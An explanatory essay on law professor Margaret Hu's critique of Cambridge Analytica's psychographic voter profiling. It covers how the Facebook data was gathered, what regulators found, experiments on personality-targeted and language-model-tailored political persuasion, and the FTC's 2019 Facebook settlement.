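# Margaret Hu on Cambridge Analytica, psychographic profiling and threats to democracy

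## The Cambridge Analytica case and the idea of "black boxing the voter"

Margaret Hu, an American law professor, argues that companies that profile and target voters using methods voters cannot see create a problem she calls "black boxing the voter". She wants regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to include protections modelled on due process in their enforcement. Due process is the US constitutional guarantee that government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which typically means notice and a chance to be heard.

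Hu spent the first decade of her legal career in the Civil Rights Division of the US Department of Justice, where she served as Special Policy Counsel. She is now a professor at William & Mary Law School in Virginia and directs its Digital Democracy Lab. Her faculty page, William & Mary Law School's *Margaret Hu*, lists courses in constitutional law, national security, privacy and election security, and her work combines these subjects. Hu (2020) made her argument about voters in *Cambridge Analytica's Black Box*, in response to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to estimate their personalities.

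### How the data moved

Cambridge Analytica began in December 2013 as a US company within the SCL Group, a largely British family of firms, and sold voter profiling and marketing to campaigns. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, also headed SCL Elections, the British company that signed many of the contracts. The most detailed account of how the two companies got their Facebook data is the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). The FTC later found in an opinion that Cambridge Analytica had broken the law through the deception alleged in the complaint.

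The project started from research by psychologists at the University of Cambridge, who had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook can predict, to a degree, their scores on the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Nix and his colleagues wanted to sell this kind of prediction to campaigns. In early 2014 they approached several Cambridge academics and reached an agreement with one, the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan.

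Facebook at that time let an app collect data from the people who logged in through it and from their Facebook friends, who had never used the app. In April 2014 the company announced that it would end access to friends' data, but it let existing apps keep that access for another year. A new app would have been subject to the stricter rule from the start, but Kogan already had one registered. He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL Elections on June 4, and repurposed the old app.

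That summer a survey company recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts. The app displayed a notice that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected each participant's Facebook User ID, a permanent number that links to the person's profile. The FTC said that Kogan, Nix and the firm added this assurance after half of the participants initially refused access. The app also collected the names, birthdates, genders, current cities and likes of participants' Facebook friends.

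Kogan had both questionnaire answers and likes for the survey-takers, so he could train an algorithm to predict the answers from the likes. He then ran it on their friends, for whom he had only likes, to produce personality scores for people who had never taken the survey. He generally wanted at least ten liked pages before he trusted a score. The last step was to match the scored profiles with US voter records that SCL supplied. The scores had little commercial value without this match, since a campaign needs to know which registered voter a profile belongs to. The first contract covered 11 states, and a second, in January 2015, added the other 39.

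News coverage usually attributes all this to a quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". Kogan told a Senate subcommittee in June 2018 that the quiz of that name was a later version, that only a few hundred people used it, and that none of its data went to SCL (U.S. Senate, *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners*, 2025).

Hu's abstract uses the best-known figure, 87 million, which is an upper estimate of how many people the app collected data about. The number whom Cambridge Analytica could profile was probably nearer a third of that. About 250,000 to 270,000 people in the United States used the app, and through them Kogan and the firm reached 50 to 65 million friends, by the FTC's count. In April 2018 Facebook's chief technology officer said that the information of "up to 87 million people" may have been improperly shared, as DW's *Facebook says more users suffered data breaches* reported.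 Facebook added that it did not know precisely what data the app had passed on or how many people were affected, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. Kogan told the Senate that SCL received about 30 million personality profiles. ICO (2020), the UK data protection regulator's final letter to Parliament, gave a similar figure of approximately 30 million US registered voters.

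### What investigators documented and what the company boasted

US campaigns certainly bought Cambridge Analytica's services. In the 2014 elections the firm worked for four political committees, which the Federal Election Commission lists as the Senate campaign of Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican Party, the congressional campaign of Art Robinson and a super PAC (an independent spending group) run by John Bolton, later President Trump's National Security Adviser. In October 2014 the firm's staff drafted talking points for Bolton that included the line "We are producing ads specifically designed for voters of a certain personality". The email appears in a New York Times report that WRAL carried as *Bolton Was Early Beneficiary of Cambridge Analytica's Facebook Data*. For the 2016 elections, the presidential campaigns of Donald Trump and Ted Cruz paid the firm nearly $6 million, and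 Bolton's group paid it over $1.1 million across the two elections, according to payment records reported in Fortune's *Watchdog Alleges Cambridge Analytica Violated Election Law* (2018).

Campaigns paid Cambridge Analytica, but the available evidence doesn't show that a personality score decided what any particular voter saw. The British regulator, the ICO, seized or obtained 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct the firm's methods from them. It suspected that some of Kogan's data, or models built on it, had informed advertising in the 2016 US presidential race, but could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used them. It did rule out the popular claim that the data Kogan supplied was used in the Brexit referendum, because that data concerned US voters.

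The company's own claims went much further. At a conference in 2016 Nix said that it could "predict the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". SCL's marketing advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Among the datasets it found evidence of, as they stood in September 2015, were these:

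| Dataset | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| National voter files | 160 million | about 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | about 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook likes | 30 million | 570 |
| Psychographic inventories | 30 million | 10 |

Someone who appeared in all five would have had about 4,100 data points, and at most 30 million people could have appeared in all of them. The ICO did not have a complete list, so the true total may be higher. Still, the personality data was only a small part of what the firm held. It consisted of ten items on roughly an eighth of the adults in the sales pitch, added to a much larger set of consumer and voter records that the firm had mostly bought on the open market.

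Its methods were ordinary too. SCL's analysts downloaded free, widely used software libraries and tested the standard models in them to find the ones that predicted best, and the ICO saw no proprietary technology in the work. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried about what their leaders were telling the public. Experiments would have to answer the separate question of whether such profiling can change votes.

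### Psychographic profiling, microtargeting and disinformation

Psychographic profiling means inferring people's personality, values or fears from data, to sort them or choose messages for them. Nix gave an example in his 2016 talk, which the mathematician David Sumpter described in written testimony to the U.S. Senate. Voters the firm classed as highly neurotic and conscientious would hear that the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms, was an "insurance policy". Traditional, agreeable voters would hear about handing that right down from father to son.

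Microtargeting is the wider practice of sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them, whether or not that data covers personality. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed advertisements for SCL, did a lot of microtargeting without personality data. The ICO found that in some campaigns it used Facebook's standard tools to pick audiences by age, location, gender and interests. In others it uploaded a campaign's own list and had Facebook find "lookalike" users who resembled the people on it.

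The file that Kogan's company returned to SCL combined predicted personality traits with scores for how often each person voted, how consistently, and for which party. Each person's data was linked to a name, an address and a voter ID.

Disinformation, meaning falsehood spread on purpose, is a separate issue because it concerns a message's content rather than its targeting. A campaign could target anxious people with the claim that the Second Amendment is an insurance policy without lying, because that claim is an opinion. A fabricated story broadcast to a whole country is disinformation but involves no targeting. Hu worries about disinformation elsewhere in her work, but her complaint in "black boxing the voter" is that the voter cannot see how a company has judged her. That complaint would hold even if every advertisement were true. It would also hold if the company used no psychology,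 because a turnout score computed from shopping records is as hidden from the voter as a neuroticism score computed from likes.

### The 2020 essay

This account draws on the essay's abstract, a summary by the editors of the special issue that included it, and Hu's other writing. The journal *Big Data & Society* devoted the issue to *The Black Box Society*, a 2015 book by the law professor Frank Pasquale about secret algorithms and the power they give their owners. A black box here is a system whose data or workings are hidden from the people it is used to judge, or too complex for them to understand. In their editorial, Brevini and Pasquale wrote that many corporations can observe people's lives directly, while outsiders have only partial knowledge of the corporations.

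Hu's abstract describes the public alarm over psychographic profiling and the FTC's response, which included a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. She notes that critics thought the response failed to adequately address privacy and other harms. She concludes that the scandal shows a need "to explore the potential for embedding due process-type inquiries and protections" in the work of agencies like the FTC. This cautious wording fits the account of her essay in the issue's online introduction, *Revisiting the Black Box Society by Rethinking the Political Economy*. There, Brevini and Pasquale (2020) describe the essay in one sentence as a survey of legal and policy remedies that others have proposed for protecting consumer data and privacy.

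Hu uses the phrase "black boxing the voter" in her abstract without defining it, so readers have to infer its meaning from the context and her other work. She also names Facebook alongside Cambridge Analytica as a company that presents the problem. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, so if it had been the only problem, there would have been little left to regulate by the time she wrote.

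Pasquale's book had treated transparency as its basic value. Five years later, the editors, Brevini and Pasquale, also asked their contributors whether transparency is a first step towards fairer use of algorithms, a demand that companies easily deflect, or something that makes matters worse by making the whole arrangement seem reasonable. The question bears directly on Hu's argument, and the answer depends on what is hidden.

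### Three opaque boxes

Hu took that up in testimony to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in November 2023. Hu (2023), in *The Philosophy of AI*, quoted Pasquale's definition of "black box AI". The term covers software that uses data the affected person cannot access, as well as software whose algorithms are hidden from that person or too complicated to restate as rules he or she could follow.

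Any one of these is enough. Cambridge Analytica clearly met the definition through secrecy, since voters could see neither their records nor the models. The case for complexity is weaker, because the firm used textbook tools and the ICO's analysts could describe in outline how the system worked once they had the servers. Much of the system's opacity therefore came from the firm keeping it secret.

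Hu then argued that the technology is only the first of three opaque boxes. The *design* box is the tool itself, including its data and algorithm. The *translation* box contains the aims and assumptions of the people who build, market and use the tool, which may be invisible even to them. The *application* box is the way a system enters society and may shape the world around people without their knowing. She was speaking about AI and constitutional government in general (she finds three matching boxes in constitutional law) and did not discuss Cambridge Analytica. Her testimony did not apply the scheme to a voter, but this section does.

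A hypothetical voter in one of the first 11 states has never heard of Kogan's survey, but a friend took it for a few dollars. Based on the few dozen pages she has liked, the algorithm gives her a high score for neuroticism. SCL matches the score to her voter record, and some weeks later an advertisement about burglars and gun rights appears in her Facebook feed.

At the design stage, the voter does not know that the score exists. She cannot tell which of her likes produced it, that the model was trained on other people's questionnaires, or that a friend's click supplied her data. If the score is wrong, she will not find out.

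Translation is harder to picture because it hides human decisions. Somebody decided that a high neuroticism score should call for a frightening message, which does not follow from the psychology. In his Senate testimony, Sumpter pointed out that the neurotic users in the original research tended to like Kurt Cobain and emo music, and that such people may have little in common with the worried gun owner Nix had in mind. Clients' interests also influenced the surveys. According to the FTC, SCL and Cambridge Analytica had national security questions added to some of them because one American client cared about the subject. The voter sees none of these decisions, and the analyst who computed her score may never have thought about them.

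In the application box, the voter sees the advertisement, but she can't know that her neighbour got a gentler one about fathers and sons, or got nothing. She can't tell whether the campaign is making other promises to other people, and a rival candidate who never sees the advertisement can't answer it. The ICO also failed here, even with search warrants and 700 terabytes of evidence.

If the firm had published its algorithm, the voter could have read a long list of Facebook pages with a numerical weight for each. She would still have needed her own record to learn her score, and the list would not have shown why anxious people were to get the frightening message or who received which version.

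The terms of service for Kogan's app also provide some direct evidence of how little disclosure can do. The terms, which Kogan submitted to the U.S. Senate, gave GSR the right to sell participants' data and use it for any purpose, and mentioned that it might collect likes from the participant's network. They were linked from the login page, but this did nothing for participants' friends, who had no reason to open that page. The title of Jonathan Obar's contribution to the special issue, "Sunlight Alone is Not a Disinfectant", makes the general point about disclosure.

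Openness is still useful. Sumpter could test Nix's boasts only because other Cambridge researchers had released an anonymised set of likes and personality scores for students to practise on. Publishing an algorithm would probably help researchers like him, journalists and regulators far more than it would help the voter, who needs her own file and some account of what was done with it.

David Carroll, an American professor, used British data protection law to demand the data that SCL held on him. The ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* records an order requiring SCL Elections to deal with his request properly. When the company did not comply, the ICO prosecuted it and secured a fine of £18,000.

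### Before and after the essay

Hu had written about related problems for some years, focusing mostly on governments. *Horizontal Cybersurveillance Through Sentiment Analysis* (Hu, 2017) examined the mining of opinion across whole populations. Such tools, she wrote, can be used to detect possible terrorism, predict protests and "gauge the mood of populations and subpopulations". She argued that they threaten both First and Fourth Amendment rights, because they are likely to chill free expression and association and they risk mass searches and seizures of data.

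Cambridge Analytica's project resembles this in that it inferred people's states of mind from data they had left for other purposes. But Cambridge Analytica was a consultancy working for a candidate, and the First and Fourth Amendments restrain only the government. This partly explains why Hu turned in 2020 to a consumer protection agency, and why she wrote of "due process-type" protections rather than simply due process.

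Hu's later article, *Critical Data Theory* (2024), offers terms for describing what the voter in the example has lost. It starts from Critical Race Theory, a school of legal thought which holds that law helps to construct racial categories. Hu argues that law and technology similarly work together to construct "suspect digital avatars", data versions of people that institutions then act upon, and that these avatars tend to entrench existing hierarchies. Under such systems, she writes, the state targets suspicious data, not necessarily suspicious people.

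The anxious voter has an avatar in this sense. The campaign addressed a record with a high neuroticism score, and it hardly mattered whether the woman herself was anxious. But the article is about policing, watchlists and mass incarceration, a line of work that goes back to Hu's 2015 article "Big Data Blacklisting", and in those settings a bad avatar can keep someone off a flight or deprive them of their liberty. A voter with a wrong personality score gets an advertisement that doesn't suit her. If she has suffered an injury, it is that she was secretly sorted and targeted for persuasion, which is harder to fit into a legal claim.

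## Does psychographic profiling change votes?

The argument that Cambridge Analytica's methods threaten democracy combines three claims: that companies can infer people's personalities from their online data, that messages matched to personality persuade better than one message sent to everybody, and that such matching swung the 2016 US election or could swing another. Companies can infer personality, though only roughly. The evidence for the other two claims is weaker, and most of it concerns outcomes other than votes.

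### Inferring personality from likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reported the best-known of the Cambridge findings that Nix hoped to turn into a product. Its 58,466 American volunteers shared their likes through a Facebook app, and most also took a personality test. The researchers built a table with one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 liked pages. They compressed the columns into 100 summary scores, based on which pages tended to attract the same people, and used regression to predict each trait from those scores. They then checked the predictions on people whose data they had not used to build the model.

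Predictions from Likes correlated with people's test scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or lower for the other three traits, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. When people took the same short test twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. Likes therefore measured openness nearly as well as the test did, partly because the test was not very consistent.

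One of the study's most quoted figures is that its model separated Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy. This means that, given one random member of each party, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does not mean that the model would correctly label 85% of an electorate.

*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a meta-analysis of such studies by Azucar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 for neuroticism. Suppose a firm labels as "anxious" the half of voters with the highest predicted neuroticism. If predicted and true scores both follow a bell curve, about 61% of the voters it labels will belong to the more neurotic half, compared with 50% if it chose voters at random. That improvement could be useful to someone buying advertisements by the million, but the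 label is weak evidence about any one voter.

SCL's models had some success making predictions about people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought the models' accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower". Nearly all of the 30 million profiled voters were people whose data had not been used in training.

### From personality to purchases

In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested personality-matched advertising on real customers in three Facebook field experiments, which reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the team selected them by likes associated with a trait, such as "Socialising" for extroverts and "Stargate" for introverts.

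Cambridge Judge Business School's *How effective is psychological targeting in advertising?* (2017) describes an experiment with advertisements for beauty products. The version for extroverts showed women dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", while the version for introverts showed a woman alone, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Across the experiments, advertisements matched to people's personalities drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. The absolute numbers were small. The beauty campaign produced about 390 purchases, according to the marketing publication WARC, so a 50% advantage there would amount to tens of sales.

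Eckles and colleagues objected that the comparison was not properly randomised, because chance alone did not decide who saw which advertisement. On Facebook the advertiser picks an audience, and the platform's algorithm then shows the advertisement to those in it who seem likely to respond. The people who saw a matched advertisement might therefore already have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought this unlikely to explain their results. The experiments are decent evidence that matching can help to sell things, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

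Votes are probably harder to change than beauty purchases. The Washington Post (2018) pointed out that many Americans care more about their party than most people care about their beauty regimens. Rival campaigns also compete for the same voters.

### Tailored messages from language models

Writing a separate message for every kind of voter used to take a lot of work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it almost instantly. This made the old fear about Cambridge Analytica more plausible and easier for researchers to test.

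Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, came closest to testing what Nix had advertised. They scored ten real political advertisements from Facebook for how much each should appeal to people high in openness, then asked British participants to rate how persuasive each one was. The first study had 440 participants and a repeat had about 800. People rated an advertisement lower the further it was from their own level of openness, but only by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch.

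The team then had language models rewrite the advertisements to appeal to people high or low in openness. The matching effect narrowly missed statistical significance with GPT-3 and was significant with the newer ChatGPT, though less than half as large as with the original advertisements.

Simchon and colleagues argued that small effects add up. In their simulation, perfect matching persuaded 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than a typical degree of mismatch did. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of the scale. Someone can find an advertisement persuasive and still vote the other way, or may have already agreed with it.

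Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured opinions instead. They asked 8,587 Americans for details such as age, religion, occupation and party. Some then read a 200-word argument on one of four policy issues, which GPT-4 had tailored to them using up to nine of these details. Others read a GPT-4 argument written without any personal details, or one tailored to the wrong details. A control group read nothing.

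Tailored arguments moved support by 4.83 percentage points relative to the control group, and generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding more personal details didn't clearly help either. Arguments tailored to the wrong details moved support by only 3.12 points, about half as much as the generic ones. A firm that has to guess at people's personalities may therefore persuade them less when it guesses wrong than if it had used a generic argument.

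Teeny and Matz replied that the experiment had used simple demographic facts, whereas their own research used rich psychological characteristics. Some of that research is about shopping. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers to fit each participant's personality profile. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts answered that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain them. They also denied having concluded that personalisation never works. The experiment is a good test of what most campaigns could do with the data they have, but it can't show whether accurate personality data would work better.

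In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages did not clearly beat generic ones. They ran two American studies, one on immigration and one on schools, with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4's messages shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The studies were large enough to detect differences of two points or more, but could easily have missed a gain of half a point from tailoring.

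Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) report a more alarming number in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. Their 820 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the debates one side received basic personal information about its opponent. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The increase in the share of people who moved is smaller than the increase in odds. If 40% moved after debating a human, for example, about 55% would move after debating GPT-4 with the personal information.

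The comparison also combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it personal information. GPT-4 without personal information also did somewhat better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Isolating the effect of the personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested personalised persuasion on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some of the models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some also had training on demographic and political details. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalising added more than one point.

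Other changes had far larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. On this evidence, voters have more to fear from a chatbot that supplies many dubious claims than from one that knows their personalities.

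The 0.43 figure is the best available estimate of what personal data adds. It is consistent with the earlier null results, because neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues could have ruled out a gain that small. But the data described opinions and demographics, not Big Five traits, and none of these experiments recorded how people voted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected that more powerful models might gain more from personal data.

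### Could it have decided 2016?

To measure Cambridge Analytica's effect on the 2016 election, a researcher would need to know which voters saw which messages, and how similar voters behaved without them. No record of this has surfaced, even among the files the ICO seized. The ICO did find signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee, so personality scores may well have played some part in Republican campaigning, although nobody has shown that they worked.

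The ICO's evidence had gaps because some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged and several senior figures refused interviews. The regulator had promised a final report on the seized servers but sent a letter instead. When the MP Kevin Brennan asked the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, why, she replied that the letter was extensive, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

Sceptics have a good case that Cambridge Analytica was doing much the same as everyone else. Its modelling tools were standard, and Ripon, the campaign tool AggregateIQ built for it, supported canvassing in person, by telephone and by email, as campaign software usually does. But ordinary tools can still change votes, so this is stronger evidence against the firm's claim to a secret weapon than against the possibility that it had some effect.

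To illustrate roughly what would have to be true for tailoring to matter, suppose a campaign targets a million people and tailoring adds half a point, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues found.

| Assumption added at each step | Extra voters who switch sides |
|---|---|
| Everyone takes in the message, and a half-point shift in opinion means that 0.5% of people switch their vote | 5,000 |
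| Only one person in five takes in the message | 1,000 |
| Only 40% of the effect survives until election day | 400 |

The one-in-five figure is invented. The 40% comes from the same experiments, in which 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Nobody measured how long the extra effect of personalisation lasted. The weakest assumption is the one that converts opinions into votes. Many people could move slightly, shifting the average by half a point on an agreement scale, without anyone changing their vote. The calculation also ignores the other side's advertising.

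Each switcher changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 10,700 votes. At 400 switchers per million people targeted, a campaign would have had to tailor messages to about 13 million people to produce that margin, in a state of about 10 million. At 5,000 per million, it would have needed to target a little over a million. Experiments on opinion cannot establish which rate is closer to the truth, and the half-point comes from conversations with chatbots, not from Facebook advertisements targeted by guesswork. An effect of this size could decide a very close election, but so could almost anything else a campaign does.

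Advertising can also affect elections by changing whether people vote. Simchon and colleagues cite a study by Haenschen, which found that targeted Facebook advertisements could raise turnout in tight contests on prominent issues. Experiments that measure only opinions would not detect changes in turnout.

### A campaign that changes no vote

A defender of Hu's complaint about "black boxing the voter" can say that secret profiling wrongs voters whether or not it persuades them.

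Suppose a campaign lawfully buys data on a million voters, scores each one for neuroticism, and sends the more anxious half a truthful advertisement about burglars. If the advertisement doesn't change the margin by which the campaign loses, has the campaign still wronged anyone?

There is a reasonable case that profiling wrongs people even if it doesn't change their votes. Someone who reads another person's diary and puts it back has wronged her, even if she never finds out and nothing in her life changes. Profiling can similarly let a company infer things people have chosen to keep to themselves. In the study by Kosinski and colleagues, fewer than 5% of the users it labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, and the model estimated sexual orientation largely from more popular likes such as Britney Spears. If making such an inference is a wrong, the company has committed it before anyone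 writes an advertisement.

Psychographic scores are guesses, and their poor accuracy weakens the comparison with a diary. A score that correlates with the truth at 0.33 is not much better than a canvasser's hunch that someone with three locks on the front door is nervous. But the canvasser will probably forget the hunch by the next street, while a company attaches its score to a name and address and can pass it on. Poor accuracy doesn't make that file safer to circulate, because, as Kosinski and colleagues warned, a prediction can endanger someone even if it is wrong. The ICO found data that appeared to come from Kogan's company and SCL in various Gmail accounts and on servers, "with little thought for effective security measures".

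It is harder to say what is wrong with the advertisement itself. Campaigns have always tried to frighten people, and a television advertisement about burglars reaches anxious voters along with everyone else. But a targeted voter doesn't know the campaign chose her for her anxiety, so she can't take that into account. Telling her might not protect her. The title of a follow-up to Simchon and colleagues' work gives its finding: *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. If that holds up, the case for telling her has to be that she is entitled to know how a campaign has judged her.

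The experiments don't refute this version of Hu's argument, but it is a different claim from the one that made Cambridge Analytica famous. The imagined campaign didn't change the election result, so any damage to democracy lies in how it treated citizens. The argument also applies to the ordinary sorting of voters that campaigns of every size do without psychology. Hu could accept this and object to all such sorting, or she could argue that personality is a special case because people expect a campaign to have a view of their politics but not of how anxious they are.

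## Due process for profiled voters and the FTC's settlement with Facebook

Hu wrote her essay partly in response to the FTC's settlement with Facebook, which the agency announced on July 24, 2019. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted 20 years of supervision. None of the terms gave people a way to see or dispute what a company had inferred about them, which Hu's proposal is meant to provide.

### What Facebook agreed to

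The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It could fine Facebook because the company was already under a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts binding duties without a trial and faces penalties for breaking them. In 2011 the FTC had accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy. The order settling the case became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information with third parties and required a privacy programme with an outside assessment every two years.

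The FTC said Facebook broke the order within months. In December 2012, Facebook removed the notice on its main privacy page that apps used by people's friends could get their information. These apps could still get the information of users who chose the most restrictive sharing settings, unless those users also found a separate page for apps. Kogan later collected friends' data in this way.

The commissioners approved the new settlement 3–2, with the Republicans in favour and the Democrats against (Common Dreams, 2019). In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019), one of the Democrats, reviewed its terms and argued that they demanded paperwork more than privacy.

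| Part of the order | What it requires | Chopra's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Board privacy committee | Independent directors oversee privacy and approve the compliance officers | They cannot veto a management decision, and Mark Zuckerberg's votes largely determine who sits on the board |
| Outside assessor | An assessor tests the privacy programme every two years without relying mainly on Facebook's word | The order sets no benchmark for an effective programme |
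| Chief executive's certifications | Zuckerberg certifies compliance every quarter and every year, and risks civil and criminal penalties if he lies | He vouches only for procedure and for knowing of no material breach |
| Privacy reviews | Facebook documents the privacy risks of each new product before launch | Facebook decides which risks are acceptable |

Chopra compared this to a regulator that tells carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for themselves whether to install them.

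The order also released Facebook, its officers and its directors from "all consumer-protection claims known by the FTC prior to June 12, 2019", wording that the Consumer Federation of America (2019) quoted and criticised. According to Chopra, the release also covered every breach of the 2012 order, including any the FTC had not discovered. He could not find another FTC order with so broad a release, and he objected that the majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg before giving him immunity. The FTC did not list the known claims it was dropping, so the public cannot tell what else it suspected.

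The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, would have taken Facebook to court, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. She warned that the order put no limits on how the company collected or used people's data.

### Was $5 billion a lot?

The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and, by the FTC's count, almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any authority had previously imposed. TechFreedom, a technology policy group wary of regulation, noted that the previous record for breaking an FTC order was the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012.

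Chopra drew the opposite lesson from the Google case. The FTC had estimated Google's gains from the violation at $4 million, so the penalty was more than five times what the company had made. By that ratio, $5 billion would suit a violation that earned Facebook roughly $900 million. Chopra thought the true gains were probably well above $5 billion, but he offered no calculation, and he complained that the majority had none either. Without an estimate of the gains, nobody can say whether Facebook came out ahead. (Chopra also thought the FTC could make Facebook forfeit its gains under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court closed that route in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.)

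TechFreedom's more serious objection was that the 2012 order did not cover misconduct by outside app developers, so a court might have allowed no penalty. This is a fair worry about Kogan's conduct, but the FTC's main charge concerned Facebook's own statements about what apps could collect, and the order did cover those. Because Facebook settled, the question never went to trial.

### The separate case against Cambridge Analytica

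The FTC filed a complaint against Cambridge Analytica the same day. The company was bankrupt and never replied. Commissioner Phillips explained in *Opinion of the Commission* that the agency's rules let it treat the alleged facts as true when a company does not answer. All five commissioners voted to find three deceptions. One was the app's promise not to collect identifiable information. The other two concerned Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving personal data lawfully from the European Union to the United States.

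None of these findings covered the tens of millions of friends, because they had received no promises through the app. The FTC also did not find that scoring people's personalities was unlawful in itself.

The final order required Cambridge Analytica to delete the personal information it had collected through the app, according to the FTC. Nix and Kogan, who settled, also had to destroy any algorithms derived from it. Deletion stops the use of a profile, but it also destroys the record a voter would need to find out what the company had concluded about her. The company itself had received due process, since the FTC served papers on its headquarters and its bankruptcy trustee and gave it two deadlines to respond.

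### Hu's argument, step by step

In her abstract Hu states a problem and a conclusion but not the steps between them. One plausible reconstruction is:

1. Companies classify voters with systems that the voters cannot see. (Hu says this herself.)
2. People classified in this way should get notice and a chance to contest the result. (Reconstructed from her phrase "due process-type" protections.)
3. The Constitution guarantees due process only against government, so a voter cannot demand it from Facebook. (Reconstructed, but standard constitutional law.)
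4. The FTC is part of the government and can write similar duties into the orders it imposes on companies. (Reconstructed from her focus on enforcement actions.)

She concludes that regulators should explore doing so. Citron and Pasquale had already proposed extending due process to private scoring. *The Scored Society* (2014) argued that people should be able to challenge adverse decisions based on scores, and that regulators should be able to test the scoring systems.

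Hu does not specify in her abstract what an order of this kind would contain. David Carroll's attempt to get his own file from SCL shows that it would need to give people a right to see their files. Carroll, who teaches at the Parsons School of Design in New York, made his request under British law because he had no such right under American law.

Carroll asked for his data in early 2017, after the election. The company sent him a spreadsheet that rated his likely partisanship and how much he cared about issues such as gun rights, without properly explaining where the ratings came from. He thought it was incomplete and complained to the ICO. The ICO's order and its prosecution of SCL did not get him the rest of his file. SCL Elections went into liquidation in April 2019.

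Carroll had to guess that the company held data on him, and most voters would never have thought to ask. An FTC order that improved on his experience might require a profiling company to:

- tell people that it has scored them, and name the clients who received the scores;
- give them their file on request, including the sources of the data and an account of how clients used the scores to choose messages;
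- let them correct or delete the file, with someone outside the company settling disputes;
- keep the records until it has answered these requests, even if it becomes insolvent.

Cambridge Analytica could have notified the voters it profiled, because it had matched its scores to names and addresses. At ten cents a letter, writing to 30 million people would have cost $3 million, while the firm and SCL had spent a little over $500,000 on the app and the analysis of its data. A message through Facebook would have been far cheaper, which is a good reason to put the duty to notify on the platform as well.

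### Is a hidden score a deprivation?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that profiled voters are owed due process at all. An advertisement does not take away anyone's life, liberty or property, and the evidence suggests that tailoring one to voters' personalities does little to change their minds.

A false and insulting score might not be enough for a due process claim either, even if a government agency had produced it. In a Jotwell review of Hu's earlier work, Pasquale explained that the Supreme Court does not treat stigma by itself as a deprivation. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, the person must also suffer some concrete harm tied to the stigma, and a voter with a high neuroticism score has no harm beyond the score itself.

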